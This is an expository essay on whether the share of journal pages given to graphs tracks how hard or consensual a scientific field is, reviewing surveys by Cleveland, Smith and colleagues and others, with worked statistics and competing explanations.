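# Graphs and hedging language as signs of how hard a scientific field is

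## What a hard field is, and what a textual sign of it would have to show

Journals in physics and chemistry devote more space to graphs than journals in psychology and sociology. Authors in the softer fields hedge more often, writing that a result "may" hold or that the data "suggest" it. Both patterns can be checked by measuring graphs and counting words, and both roughly follow the familiar ranking of the sciences from hard to soft. Their cause is much less clear. Graphs and hedges might reflect how far researchers in a field agree with one another, or they might be habits that students pick up in training. The cause determines whether an outsider can learn anything about the state of a field such as AI alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend) by counting its graphs and hedges.

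### Three things people mean by "hard"

People ranked the sciences long before they called them hard or soft. In the nineteenth century the French philosopher Auguste Comte ordered the sciences by the generality and complexity of what they study, from astronomy through physics and chemistry to biology and sociology. Shapin (2022), in *Hard science, soft science*, traced the terms "hard" and "soft" to the United States after the Second World War, where scientists and politicians were arguing over which disciplines the new National Science Foundation should fund. He also collected the criteria people have given for hardness, among them controlled experiment, quantitative tools, precision, prediction, reproducibility, speed of progress, consensus and objectivity. People who use the terms seldom say which criteria they have in mind, and Shapin found "little coherence" in their assumptions.

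Hardness here means how far people see a field as exact, cumulative and agreed on its methods. The researchers who ran the graph surveys measured it by having judges rate each discipline and averaging the ratings, so their scores record a field's reputation. That reputation is steady. Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, note that physicists and sociologists alike put physics and chemistry at the top and sociology and political science at the bottom. In 1972 Lodahl and Gordon asked university staff in four disciplines to rank seven fields by how much consensus each had on law, theory and methodology, and the respondents largely agreed on the order. But Pfeffer (1993), in *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science*, pointed out that such a survey may pick up perceived consensus and miss the actual level. Raters can agree because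 they have all heard the same thing about a field, and a political scientist who ranks chemistry is mostly repeating common knowledge about it.

Consensus is the degree to which researchers in a field agree on its findings, methods and standards. It became central to the discussion through Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who argued in 1962 that a mature field has a paradigm, a past achievement that fixes which questions, theories and methods count as legitimate. A paradigm lets researchers build on their predecessors' work instead of splitting into schools and arguing over foundations. The sociologist Randall Collins proposed in 1994 that discovery also produces consensus. In his account, new research technology reveals new phenomena, and scientists win more credit by studying these than by contesting old results, so they leave old disputes behind and agreement grows.

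Fanelli (2010), in *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, describes a field's hardness as the extent to which data and theories settle questions, rather than prestige, political belief or taste. On that description, agreement alone does not make a field hard, because researchers can agree for bad reasons. Fanelli and Glänzel (2013), in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, therefore slightly overstate the case when they hold that all definitions of hard science converge on consensus. Pfeffer thought that consensus depends partly on the subject and partly on social practices, and he blamed the weak consensus in his own field, the study of organizations, in part on the value its members place on diversity of theory and method. If he was right, a field could become more united by changing its social practices, without learning anything more about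 its subject.

The remaining sense of "hard", and the closest to Comte's, is that a field's subject matter is simple. Fanelli and Glänzel give a rough list of what makes a system complex: the number and diversity of its elements, the number and non-linearity of the interactions between them, and the extent of outside influences. Sanbonmatsu, Cooley and Butner (2021), in *The Impact of Complexity on Methods and Findings in Psychological Science*, add that complex systems are shaped by their history and change while scientists study them. People, unlike electrons, may start to behave differently when they learn of a finding about people.

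Complexity is supposed to explain why researchers in some fields agree less. Complex systems are harder to isolate, and researchers who study them replace experiments with observation and repeat one another's studies less often and less successfully, so disputes stay open. Fanelli and Glänzel call this causal link "the best explanation we have", but they don't equate simplicity with consensus. They leave room for high-consensus fields in the social sciences and for soft ones within physics and biology. Mathematics illustrates the difference between simplicity and consensus, since it has no physical subject matter, simple or complex, yet mathematicians probably agree on their results more than anyone else.

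Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure a field's hardness. A later paper by Fanelli, *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge*, says that softness "has no precise definition" and proposes a formula to quantify it, with terms for a field's accumulated effects, accuracy, reproducibility and bias.

### Why researchers turned to the printed page

Philosophers had looked more directly for abstract principles that separate hard fields from soft ones, and sociologists for differences in things like consensus. Smith, Best and colleagues (2000), in *Scientific Graphs and the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, wrote that both had met with "limited success". The philosophers, however, were mostly trying to tell science from pseudoscience. Karl Popper did this by asking whether an observation could refute a theory, and Imre Lakatos by contrasting progressive and degenerating research programmes.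 Shapin remarks that few philosophers had much interest in so crude a scale as hard and soft.

In 1983 the sociologist Stephen Cole examined how scientists judged one another's grant applications and publications. He distinguished the core of a discipline, which is what its undergraduate textbooks teach, from the research frontier, where researchers are still producing the knowledge. Physics had a larger and firmer core than sociology, but he found few differences between the disciplines at the frontier.

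Published text avoided both the cost of surveys and the problem of hearsay, because it already exists in bulk and its authors did not write it to answer a question about their field's standing. Salancik, Staw and Pondy reasoned in 1980 that researchers who share a vocabulary spend less space defining terms, so doctoral dissertations and their abstracts should be shorter in fields with more consensus. Fanelli lists other proxies, including the ratio of theories to laws in introductory textbooks, the age at which scientists win the Nobel prize, how often lecturers pause in front of undergraduates, and the share of journal space given to graphs.

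A textual marker is a countable feature of published text or layout that someone uses as a sign of something about the field. Examples are dissertation length, graph area and the rate of hedging. Every marker comes from some genre, a type of text with shared purposes and conventions, such as the research article, the review, the textbook or the forum post. A chemist may hedge a new finding in an article and state it flatly in a handout for students a week later, even though her field has not changed. Anyone who compares articles from one field with textbooks from another could therefore mistake a difference between the genres for a difference between the fields.

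### Correlating with a thing and measuring it

A measure has construct validity to the extent that it measures what its users say it measures. Correlation is not enough to establish this. In a primary school, children with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older and have had more lessons. Ranking the pupils by shoe size could therefore give a fairly similar order to ranking them by a reading test. But shoe size does not measure reading, since it would be a poor guide to reading ability among children of the same age, and giving a child larger shoes would not improve their reading.

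Derek de Solla Price proposed in 1970 to tell hard fields from soft ones by the percentage of an article's references that are no more than five years old. He reasoned that hard sciences absorb new results quickly and move on, and his index matched the accepted ranking of fields well. Cole, Cole and Dietrich then showed that his result came from the growth rates of the literatures. If a literature doubles every seven years, the share of it published in the last five is 1 − 2^(−5/7), or about 39 per cent, so an author who picked references from it at random would score 39. If it doubled every four years, the same author would score 58, even if the field settled disputes no sooner. Graph area and hedging have the same kind of support as Price's index, a good correlation with the accepted ranking and a plausible explanation for it.

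### The inference, premise by premise

To get from a count on the page to a claim about agreement in the field, one has to argue roughly as follows.

1. Fields differ in consensus.
2. Consensus changes how authors write and illustrate.
3. Nothing else that differs between fields produces the same change.
4. So the text feature measures consensus.

A correlation between a marker and rated hardness shows that the marker is associated with a field's reputation, but it does not establish any of the premises. The marker may even have contributed to that reputation, since a judge who has seen many clear graphs in physics journals may call physics hard partly for that reason. Fanelli and Glänzel saw a similar risk of circularity in the databases that sort journals into disciplines, because the people who drew up the categories may have had the hierarchy in mind.

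Evidence that fields differ in consensus has to be independent of the marker. One can check whether independent referees give the same grant proposal the same grade, compare what different textbooks in a field present as established, or ask researchers whether they accept particular findings in their own specialty. Cole's distinction between core and frontier complicates the inference from marker to consensus, because the surveys of graphs and hedges draw on research articles, which come from the frontier, where he found the disciplines much alike. A defender of the inference can reply that an article relies on the core even while it adds to the frontier, and that a firm core lets the author leave a great deal unsaid. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim. The marker would then reflect how much a field has settled in the past, and would be weak evidence of how far its members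 agree on the questions now open.

Comparing many fields at one date gives only weak evidence that consensus changes how authors write, because it doesn't show the direction of influence. Smith and colleagues adopted the sociologist Bruno Latour's idea that graphs put phenomena into a compact and persuasive form. If graphs persuade, they may help bring about agreement as well as follow from it. A stronger test, though a tedious one, would be to read the literature on a single controversy in order, from the first dispute to the settlement. If consensus drives the writing, hedges on the disputed claim should become rarer as researchers come to accept it, and any effect on graphs should appear only after they agree.

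The argument depends most on the premise that nothing else produces the same change, and there are strong rival explanations to exclude. The most serious is complexity. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues argue that psychologists have to write "often", "sometimes" and "tends to" because the effects they study vary between people and settings, and that messy results fit tables better than graphs. This explanation doesn't involve consensus. Two clinicians who agree completely that a treatment helps some patients but not others will both write that it "often" works. Complexity may also reduce agreement, in which case it would be a common cause of low consensus and hedging, just as getting older makes children both read better and wear larger shoes.

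Convention is another rival explanation. Fanelli lists among the objections to all such proxies that they may show only cultural differences between "academic tribes". He and Glänzel later answered that many disciplines suffer from physics envy, so if research practices were arbitrary, most fields would by now look like astrophysics on the surface. This argument is ingenious but not decisive, because a young sociologist who envies physicists still has to satisfy the sociologists who review for sociology journals. They also argued that no single author controls some of their measures, such as how many references two papers share. That defence does not work for hedges, because an author chooses each "may". Fanelli and Glänzel themselves expected another choice of words, the use of "I" and "we", to depend more on tradition and journal style than their other measures did.

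To bear on the third premise, then, a comparison must hold a rival explanation constant. Researchers can compare fields within one genre, follow one author from one genre to another, or look for two fields with equally complex subjects but different levels of agreement. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues describe a study of lecturers that used this kind of control. Lecturers in the social sciences and humanities said "uh" and "um" more often than natural scientists did when teaching their subjects. The difference disappeared when researchers interviewed lecturers from all these fields about a common topic, teaching. So the pauses came from the material, not from the lecturers being more hesitant people. The control does not show whether the material caused the pauses by being complex or by being in dispute, and a test of hedging would have to separate those two causes.

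The conclusion uses "measures", which is a stronger claim than "predicts". Shoe size helps predict how well a child reads, but only if one does not know the child's age. A marker that failed the third premise could likewise be a rough guide to a field about which one knows nothing else, provided that the field resembles those in the original survey and publishes in the same genres. To call the marker a measure, one would want it to keep working where the factors that usually accompany consensus are absent, for instance between specialties that study equally complex things, or within one field before and after its members come to agree.

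## The share of journal pages given to graphs

In 1984 the statistician William Cleveland published a survey of how much space scientific journals gave to graphs. He belonged to a Bell Laboratories group working on better ways to draw graphs, and he thought statisticians could lead in improving how scientists used them. Cleveland was not testing a theory about hard and soft fields, but Smith and colleagues were when they adopted his measure sixteen years later. They also used his measurements for their comparison of disciplines.

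### Measuring graph area

The measure is called fractional graph area:

fractional graph area = total area of the data graphs ÷ total page area of the articles sampled

Suppose an article has ten pages of 400 square centimetres each, and its graphs cover 480 square centimetres. Its fractional graph area is 480 ÷ 4,000 = 0.12. Fractional table area is the same ratio for tables, so 200 square centimetres of tables in the same article would give 0.05.

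A journal's score is the total graph area in all its sampled articles divided by their total page area, so long articles carry more weight. If the journal's only other sampled article had thirty pages and no graphs, the journal would score 480 ÷ 16,000, or 0.03, whereas the average of the two articles' scores would be 0.06. Anyone comparing a field of short reports with a field of long essays has to know which calculation produced the figures.

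A data graph is a figure that plots quantities against a scale, such as a line graph, scatterplot, bar chart or histogram. Tables, photographs, equations, flow charts and conceptual diagrams that show the parts of a theory as boxes and arrows do not count. The encyclopedia article *Statistical Graphics* distinguishes graphs that present or help to analyse data from graphs that show theoretical quantities, such as the power curves of a statistical test. The supply and demand curves in an economics paper are usually theoretical. They have axes but no data, so they don't count as data graphs, and including them would make economics look more graphical than it is.

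Fractional graph area counts misleading graphs the same as good ones, so a field could score high on it with graphs that mislead readers. *Graphical integrity issues in open access publications* (2021), an automated survey, checked whether graphs followed the principle of proportional ink, which requires the inked area representing a number to be proportional to that number. A bar chart whose axis starts at 50 breaks the principle, because the bar for 60 is twice as tall as the bar for 55. Papers in psychology and computer science broke it more often than papers in chemistry and biology. *Replacing bar graphs of continuous data with more informative graphics* (2022) introduced a program that screens papers for common types of graph, and found that authors in many fields misuse bar graphs to show continuous data more often than they use them correctly to show counts and proportions.

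### Cleveland's 57 journals

Graphs took up between 0 and 31 per cent of the page area in the journals Cleveland surveyed. The share was far higher in natural science journals than in mathematics or social science journals. The low share in mathematics counts against treating graph area as a measure of hardness. The survey included four sociology journals, and *Statistical Graphics*, which reproduces the results, remarks that graphs "seldom appear in sociological publications".

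The journals differed mainly in how many graphs they printed, and much less in how large they printed them. Fractional graph area is the product of these two things:

fractional graph area = graphs per page × average area of a graph ÷ area of a page

If the ten-page article above has six graphs of 80 square centimetres each, its share is again 0.6 × 80 ÷ 400 = 0.12. Doubling either the number of graphs or their size would raise the share to 0.24. The variation in the survey came mainly from the number of graphs, which is mostly up to the author, so the results reflect something about how scientists present their work. Variation in size might have reflected little more than the habits of typesetters, who decide whether a figure spans one column or two.

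Cleveland found that social science journals often printed large amounts of observational data without graphing them. He attributed differences between fields, such as sociologists printing fewer graphs, to how each field represented its data rather than how much it had.

Best, Smith and Stubbs (2001) found in *Graph use in psychology and other sciences* that journals on animal behaviour devote about one-sixth of their page space to graphs, which they describe as close to the level in biology and physics. The highest share Cleveland found for a journal was 31 per cent, nearly twice that level. Journals within a discipline can therefore differ widely from its average.

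These measurements are also old. Cleveland measured printed pages when figures took much more work to draw than they do now and authors could not move spare graphs to an online supplement. The ranking of the fields may well still hold, but one-sixth is not a reliable estimate of the normal share for a physics paper today.

### Setting graph area against rated hardness

Smith and colleagues asked psychology faculty and graduate students to rate the hardness of each discipline on a ten-point scale. The judges rated physics hardest and sociology softest. Across seven disciplines, the correlation between average rating and fractional graph area was .97, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means there is no linear relation.

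Biancani reports in *A Hard Science is Good to Find* that the graph figures came from 50 randomly chosen articles in each of 30 journals. Cleveland had already measured all 1,500 articles, work he called "detailed and intensive", so reusing his figures saved a great deal of labour. It also made the test more trustworthy, because he had finished measuring long before Smith and colleagues compared his graph areas with their ratings. A coder who hopes to find more graphs in physics may be generous with the doubtful cases there.

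The choice of judges is a weaker point. They all came from one discipline, near the middle of the usual ranking, so they probably had little first-hand knowledge of the harder fields.

Smith and colleagues then made the same comparison across ten specialties within psychology and found a correlation of .93. This result is slightly lower but more informative, because physicists and sociologists differ in training, funding, style guides and almost everything else that might affect how a page looks. Psychologists who study perception and those who study personality have much more in common, and many write for journals that use the same publication manual. The correlation is still high when these differences are smaller, so the conventions that separate whole disciplines cannot fully explain it. The specialties still differ in subject matter, however. A researcher who times how fast a rat presses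 a lever has a simpler system to describe than one who studies why marriages fail, and her measurements are also easier to plot as a curve.

Best and colleagues also report a correlation of .93 between graph use and hardness across the subfields of psychology. All three wrote the earlier paper with two others, and the figure most likely describes the same finding, so it should not count as a replication. In the psychology journals rated hardest, graphs took up .12 and .10 of the page area, less than the one-sixth that the paper reports for animal behaviour. An article at .12 would give a little over one page in ten to graphs, much like the worked example.

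Best and colleagues add that the relation holds for psychology textbooks as well as journal articles. In Cole's terms, it holds at the core of a subfield and not only at the frontier. The textbook result makes it less likely that the relation is due to something peculiar to journal articles, such as what referees ask for. It is not wholly independent evidence, though, because textbook authors often work in the subfield they describe and borrow figures from its articles.

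### Tables, significance tests and other pictures

Latour calls any written or drawn record of a phenomenon an inscription. Graphs are one kind, and tables, photographs and equations are others. If hard fields simply had more data, or tried harder to look scientific, one would expect them to print more inscriptions of several kinds.

Tables show the opposite pattern, at least within psychology. *Constructing Knowledge* (2002), by Smith, Best and three co-authors, reported that the harder subfields used fewer tables and fewer inferential statistics, the significance tests researchers use to judge whether a pattern in a sample could be due to chance. *An initial survey of fractional graph and table area in behavioral journals* (2008), by Kubina, Kostewicz and Datchuk, likewise found that journals with less graph space generally had more table space. So the softer subfields are no less quantitative,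 but their researchers rely more on tables and significance tests to present their data. This supports Cleveland's view that fields differ in how they represent data.

History also suggests a link between significance testing and the shortage of graphs. According to *Statistical Graphics*, graphs developed at the same pace as statistics until the 1930s, when R. A. Fisher and others turned the discipline towards formal inference. Fisher's *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925) has a short chapter on diagrams, followed by many tables but only five more figures, none of which shows data. Best and colleagues note that graph use has varied widely since the early nineteenth century and attribute this partly to some fields' growing reliance on inferential statistics. A field can therefore lose graph area because its members adopt a new statistical method. If psychologists published fewer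 graphs because they had learned to run significance tests, that would not necessarily mean that psychology had become softer or that psychologists disagreed more.

Arsenault, Smith and Beauchamp (2006), in *Visual Inscriptions in the Scientific Hierarchy*, extended the survey of seven disciplines to illustrations other than graphs. Harder sciences used more of these too, but photographs were most common in the biomedical fields and conceptual diagrams in the soft sciences. Counting every figure as a graph will therefore overstate the use of graphs in some soft fields. Computer programs can easily make this mistake because it is simpler to detect a figure than to identify its type.

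Neither tables nor equations were systematically related to hardness in this survey. The result for equations is more surprising, because people often think of hard sciences as mathematical, and the sociologist Norman Storer defined hardness in 1967 by how much a field uses mathematics. Arsenault and colleagues suggest that how scientific a discipline is may depend more on its use of visual displays than on its use of mathematics. But the survey covered only seven disciplines. With so few, a correlation must reach about .75 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate relation between equations and hardness.

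Softer subfields of psychology print more tables than harder ones, but softer disciplines do not consistently print more tables than harder disciplines. A high fractional table area might therefore be a sign of softness in a psychology journal but not in a medical one.

| Feature | Across seven disciplines | Across subfields of psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Data graphs | More in harder fields (r = .97) | More in harder subfields (r = .93) |
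| Tables | No systematic relation | Fewer in harder subfields |
| Inferential statistics | Not surveyed | Fewer in harder subfields |
| Non-graph illustrations | More in harder fields | Not surveyed |
| Equations | No systematic relation | Not surveyed |

### What a correlation from ten points is worth

The correlation of .93 is based on ten points, one for each specialty. Measuring more articles would locate each point more precisely but would not add points. A confidence interval, calculated with Fisher's transformation, shows how much chance might have affected the correlation. The transformation is needed because correlations close to 1 have little room to rise and a lot of room to fall, so they vary lopsidedly from sample to sample. It stretches the scale so that the variation becomes roughly normal.

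1. Transform the correlation: z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)] = ½ ln(1.93 ÷ 0.07) = 1.658.
2. Find the standard error, which depends only on the number of points: 1 ÷ √(n − 3) = 1 ÷ √7 = 0.378.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives limits for z of 0.918 and 2.399.
4. Turn the limits back into correlations with r = (e^(2z) − 1) ÷ (e^(2z) + 1). They come to about .72 and .98.

Even the lower limit is a strong correlation, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern. But the interval is wide enough that a straight-line relation could account for anywhere from about half to nearly all of the variation in either quantity (this share is the square of the correlation). If it is half, some subfields will lie well away from the line. The same steps for the seven disciplines, with r = .97 and a standard error of 0.5, give an interval from about .80 to above .99.

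These intervals are probably too narrow. The method assumes that the fields are a random, independent sample, but researchers picked them, and neighbouring specialties share methods, journals and sometimes staff. Two specialties that got their graphing habits from the same laboratories are closer to one observation than to two. If the ten specialties held only as much independent information as six, the lower limit would fall from .72 to .48.

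A high correlation can also come from a single gap between two groups. For example, three hard fields might have ratings of 8, 8.5 and 9 and graph areas of .17, .16 and .15, while three soft fields have ratings of 3, 3.5 and 4 and graph areas of .04, .03 and .02. The correlation across all six is .96, yet within each group the harder fields give less space to graphs. Such data would support a division into two groups, but not a gradual hierarchy within either. The psychology result is some evidence against this reading of the seven disciplines, because it shows a strong relation inside one of them. But psychology is itself divided between laboratory work on perception, learning and the brain and the study of personality and social life, so its correlation could also come from a gap between two groups.

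The scatter of points shows whether a correlation is a fair summary of the data. *Statistical Graphics* illustrates this with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe made up in 1973. All four have the same correlation and fitted line. In one the line is a fair summary, in another the points follow a curve, in a third one stray point distorts the line, and in the last the line depends entirely on a single point. With seven or ten fields, including one unusual discipline can change the correlation a good deal, and so can leaving a discipline out. Biancani gives the usual order of seven fields as physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, psychology, economics and sociology. Adding a field that people consider hard and that prints few graphs would lower the correlation.

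### Why the result does not carry over to single articles

Averaging removes most of the differences between articles. In physics, a theorist may publish twenty pages with no data graphs, while an experimenter fills half of her paper with them. The average for physics includes both papers and can fall on the line even though neither paper is close to it.

One can work out how much the relation weakens. Take the same number of articles from each field, and give every article the hardness rating of its field. Then, across all the articles,

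r(articles) = r(fields) × s(between) ÷ √[s(between)² + s(within)²]

where s(between) is the standard deviation of the field averages and s(within) is the standard deviation of articles around the average of their own field. Suppose that the field averages have a standard deviation of .05 and articles within a field one of .10. These values are only an illustration, but it would be no surprise to find articles varying more than fields do. The fraction comes to .45, and a correlation of .93 between fields shrinks to .42 between articles. The hardness of its field would then account for about 17 per cent of the variation in how much of an article consists of graphs. Given one paper with no graphs, a reader would have only a weak reason to guess that it came from a soft field.

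That calculation still concerns the field's hardness. The surveys did not rate single articles, so they don't show that a paper with many graphs is more rigorous, or its claims better established, than a paper with few. Within a field, the relation among articles could be absent or even reversed. In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson gave a well-known example of such a reversal from the United States census. States with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants were on average less literate than people born in the country. This happened because immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was already high. Similarly, in a field that uses many graphs, an author might plot a disputed effect in several ways and mention an accepted one only briefly in the text.

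The same caution applies to journals, though less strongly. The average of 50 articles is much steadier than the figure for a single article, but a journal can have an editor who likes graphs or a specialty that needs them.

### Ratings of hardness and agreement among researchers

The surveys compared graph area with psychologists' ratings of the hardness of other fields on a ten-point scale. Retellings can misstate this, as when Biancani describes fractional graph area as correlating with scientists' perceptions of "the level of paradigm development", which in Kuhn's sense includes agreement on methods and questions. A single rating does not show which sense of "hard" a judge had in mind.

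Some influences on the ratings have nothing to do with how a field works. People tend to see a field as softer when a higher proportion of its members are women, even within science and engineering. That matters for psychology, where the proportion of women varies by specialty. Averaging many judges' ratings does not remove a bias they share.

How much the surveys tell us about consensus therefore depends on how closely rated hardness follows consensus, which they did not measure. The dependence can be put in numbers. If graph area and rated hardness have a correlation of a, and rated hardness and consensus have a correlation of b, then the correlation between graph area and consensus must lie within

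ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

If a is .97 and b is .9, the correlation between graph area and consensus lies between .77 and .98, and graph area would be a good guide to consensus. If b is .5, the correlation lies between .27 and .70. If b is zero, it lies between −.24 and .24. Even a correlation as high as .97 is compatible with all these possibilities.

Cole found no systematic differences in consensus between the top and bottom of the hierarchy, which is some reason to fear that b is small. But Simonton (2004), in *Psychology's status as a scientific discipline*, combined seven indicators of a field's scientific status into one score and found them internally consistent. The seven included graph prominence and consensus in peer evaluation. He kept five other indicators, including rated hardness, out of the score so that he could check it against them. The consistency of the seven suggests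 that fields with more graphs tend to have more agreement among referees. It does not show how strong that relation is, since seven indicators can be consistent overall even if two of them are only loosely related.

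## Why harder fields might print more graphs

There are three main explanations for the link between graph area and rated hardness. Graphs may persuade readers and so help to produce agreement. Researchers in hard fields may get cleaner results, which are easier to plot. Or fields may have different habits of presentation, in which case a field could double its graph area by changing its style guide without increasing agreement among its members.

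### Graphs as a means of persuasion

In the 1970s Latour watched biologists at the Salk Institute in California turn rat tissue into curves on paper. He later argued, in what is called his graphism thesis, that much of the power of science comes from conversions like this. A tissue sample is perishable and hard to move, but a curve is flat, keeps its shape and fits in an envelope. A colleague can lay it over a curve from another laboratory, or print it beside the sentence it is meant to support. Anyone who doubts the sentence then has to find fault with the instrument, samples or calculations behind the curve, and may eventually need their own laboratory to do so. Most doubters give up long before that, so disputes should end sooner in fields whose members can produce such records.

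Tables, like graphs, are flat, portable and easy to combine with others, and a sceptic needs just as much equipment to challenge the numbers in them. If these properties explained why harder disciplines print more graphs, those disciplines would print more tables too, and they don't. The thesis therefore has to rest on something that graphs do and tables do not. *Comprehending conflicting science-related texts* (Isberner, Richter and colleagues, 2013) describes several possible explanations from earlier work. Readers recognise and compare patterns more easily in a graph, and a graph may make them feel they have witnessed the result themselves.

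Isberner and colleagues also tested whether graphs make a text more believable. They gave 77 students two web articles on opposite sides of a controversy, either the health risks of mobile phone radiation or the promise of biomass as a source of energy. Each student read one article with two graphs and one with two tables. The researchers varied which side had the graphs, so neither side benefited overall. The graphs and tables only repeated facts from the text that had no bearing on its argument. One graph, for example, showed how many people said they could not live without their mobile phones. After each article, the students judged whether eight statements paraphrased from it were plausible.

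On average the graphs made no significant difference. Their effect depended on the students' experience, which the researchers had measured four weeks earlier with tests on the topic and on the conventions of scientific graphs. Students one standard deviation above average in experience found an estimated 78 per cent of the statements plausible with graphs and 74 per cent with tables, a difference that could be due to chance. For students one standard deviation below average, the estimates were 69 per cent with graphs and 77 per cent with tables, a significant difference. The researchers had expected less experienced readers to be unaffected by graphs. They later suggested that the box plots, a less common kind of graph, might have made the article harder to process.

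A better-known result has not held up well. In 2014 Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that people were more likely to believe a drug worked when its description included a trivial graph. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen later ran four replications, with more than 600 participants in all, and found that adding the graph made the text no more persuasive.

These experiments count against the idea that graphs persuade by making a text look scientific. They are a weaker test of Latour's thesis, because he was describing experts who confront each other with the data in dispute, and Isberner and colleagues deliberately kept such data out of their graphs. A fairer test would compare how soon specialists accepted claims with equally strong evidence, some first published as graphs and others as tables. Specialists should accept the graphed claims sooner if graphs help to produce agreement, but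 if authors merely plot whatever is clean, there should be no difference, because the evidence is equally strong.

### Clean results are easier to plot

Simonton offered a simpler explanation. He wrote that results in the physical sciences are "so clean, and the effect sizes so large", that authors can easily show them in a picture, with small error bars around a fitted curve. Psychologists and especially sociologists study more complex things, so they may have to put their findings in statistical tables, with asterisks to mark the significant ones. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues adopted his explanation.

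A small calculation shows how much the size of an effect matters. Suppose that the scores in two groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, and let d be the difference between the group means in standard deviations. The two distributions then overlap by

overlap = 2Φ(−d ÷ 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If d is 3, the overlap is 13 per cent. With only five animals in each group, a reader who looks at the plotted points will usually see two clusters. If d is 0.2, a typical small effect in psychology, the overlap is 92 per cent. With 400 people in each group, the expected test statistic is

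t = d × √(n ÷ 2) = 0.2 × √200 = 2.8

which is comfortably significant. Yet a reader who looks at the 800 points will see a single cloud. The author needs the test to show that there is a difference at all.

Complex subjects also have more variables, and Sanbonmatsu and colleagues note that surveys let researchers measure many of them cheaply. A sociologist who relates income to twelve characteristics of a person can report the results in one table with twelve rows, whereas plotting each relation separately would take twelve graphs. The sociologist would therefore have reason to use a table even if all twelve effects were large.

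The best evidence for the clean-data explanation comes from comparisons within psychology. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues describe a large project in which researchers repeated published psychology studies. Only 36 per cent of the repeats gave significant results, against 97 per cent of the originals. Effects were weaker in social psychology than in cognitive psychology, and the findings replicated less often. This fits the surveys of graphs, in which subfields closer to laboratory work tend to have higher graph areas. But the comparison is again between whole subfields, which differ in more than the strength of their effects. Cognitive psychologists, for instance, more often test the same person many times, which reduces noise and also produces the kind of series that people like to plot.

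Weak effects make graphs less attractive to authors, but even messy results can be graphed. In the example with 400 people in each group, the author could plot only the two means with their standard errors. Each standard error is 1 ÷ √400, or 0.05 standard deviations, so the means are four standard errors apart and the error bars do not touch. If the vertical axis covers only the region around the means, a small effect looks as clean as a result from physics. The psychologist Jessica Witt argues that readers grasp the size of an effect without effort when its visual size matches its actual size. An author who follows her advice will draw a small effect small, and may well conclude that the graph isn't worth the space.

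If the clean-data explanation is right, graph area should increase with effect size even within one journal, where training and house style vary much less. It should also increase when a better instrument reduces the noise in a specialty's measurements, even if editors and policies stay the same.

### Training, journal policy and software

Convention could produce the same pattern without any difference in the data. Students learn to present results by copying the papers they read, as their supervisors and referees did. A statistics package that prints a table by default makes a table the easiest thing to paste into a draft. Before computers, graphs also took time to draw and cost money to print, so a field with poorer laboratories might have settled on tables and kept using them after the cost had fallen.

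Software that detects figures now lets researchers track such habits across many fields and years. *Replacing bar graphs of continuous data with more informative graphics* covers 227,998 papers published between 2010 and 2020 in 23 mostly biomedical fields. The program converts each page to an image and uses a neural network to check for nine kinds of figure. In 2020, the share of papers that used bar graphs to show continuous data ranged from 4 to 58 per cent across fields. These graphs were common in biochemistry and cell biology and rare in nursing and dentistry. Some of this variation probably comes from the research itself, because cell biologists often compare a few treatments and nursing researchers often survey patients.

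The changes over time are better evidence that convention influences which graphs a field uses. A widely read 2015 paper argued that bar graphs hide how continuous data are distributed, and journals including *PLOS Biology* then encouraged authors to use other graphs. By 2020 the use of bar graphs for continuous data appeared to be falling in immunology, physiology and neuroscience, and authors in most of the fields that relied on bar graphs were using more informative types more often. Immunologists' data had not become easier to plot as dots in those few years. Still, the researchers who tracked these changes ran no formal statistical tests and did not compare similar journals with and without a policy on bar graphs. The use of bar graphs for continuous data seemed to be increasing in biochemistry and genetics, despite the same public criticism.

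These results show that conventions influence which graph an author chooses, but they are much weaker evidence of how many graphs a field prints. The program records whether a paper contains a type of figure, so a paper with one box plot counts the same as a paper with ten. It does not detect line graphs or scatterplots, and the sample does not include physics or sociology. A survey of graph area would need a program that outlines each graph and measures it.

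Such a program would also have to be very accurate in fields with few graphs. When the researchers tried theirs on 1,107 biology preprints, it found 17 of the 20 that contained a particular kind of flow chart, but also flagged 26 that did not. Most of its detections were false, even though it wrongly flagged only about one in forty of the preprints without such a chart. The same kind of error would inflate the measured graph area of sociology far more, in proportion, than that of physics, making the difference between them look smaller than it is.

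### Behaviour analysis as a test case

Behaviour analysis is a good field for comparing the explanations because its members study much the same thing as other psychologists but use different methods. They follow the psychologist B. F. Skinner in studying how the behaviour of individual people and animals changes with its consequences. Kubina and colleagues measured graph area in 11 of the field's journals. Taken together, the journals fell in the range of the social sciences, but the most established ones fell in the range of the natural sciences. Isberner and colleagues give Cleveland's average graph areas as .14 for natural science journals and .03 for social science journals, with almost no overlap between the two groups.

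A journal about behaviour can therefore resemble a natural science journal in graph area, which counts against the view that a field's subject matter determines its graph area. The clean-data explanation could still hold, since the established journals may publish more tightly controlled experiments. But the field's method offers a more direct explanation. Skinner's early work relied on cumulative records, graphs that show every response from every subject. Behaviour analysts still prefer to establish an effect by controlling the conditions and repeating the experiment, and they have long been sceptical of significance tests.

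In a typical experiment of this kind, a researcher records how often a rat presses a lever under one schedule of rewards, changes the schedule, and then restores the original one. If the rate shifts each time, the reader can see the effect in a graph of that one rat's lever presses, so the researcher has little need for a table of group averages.

Studying subjects individually also tends to produce clean data. A researcher who does this and finds a lot of variation tries to remove its source, whereas one who compares groups can average it out by recruiting more subjects. So how clean the results are depends partly on the method. This makes it hard to separate the effect of clean data from that of convention, because behaviour analysts' tradition of plotting individual subjects leads them to run experiments whose results are worth plotting.

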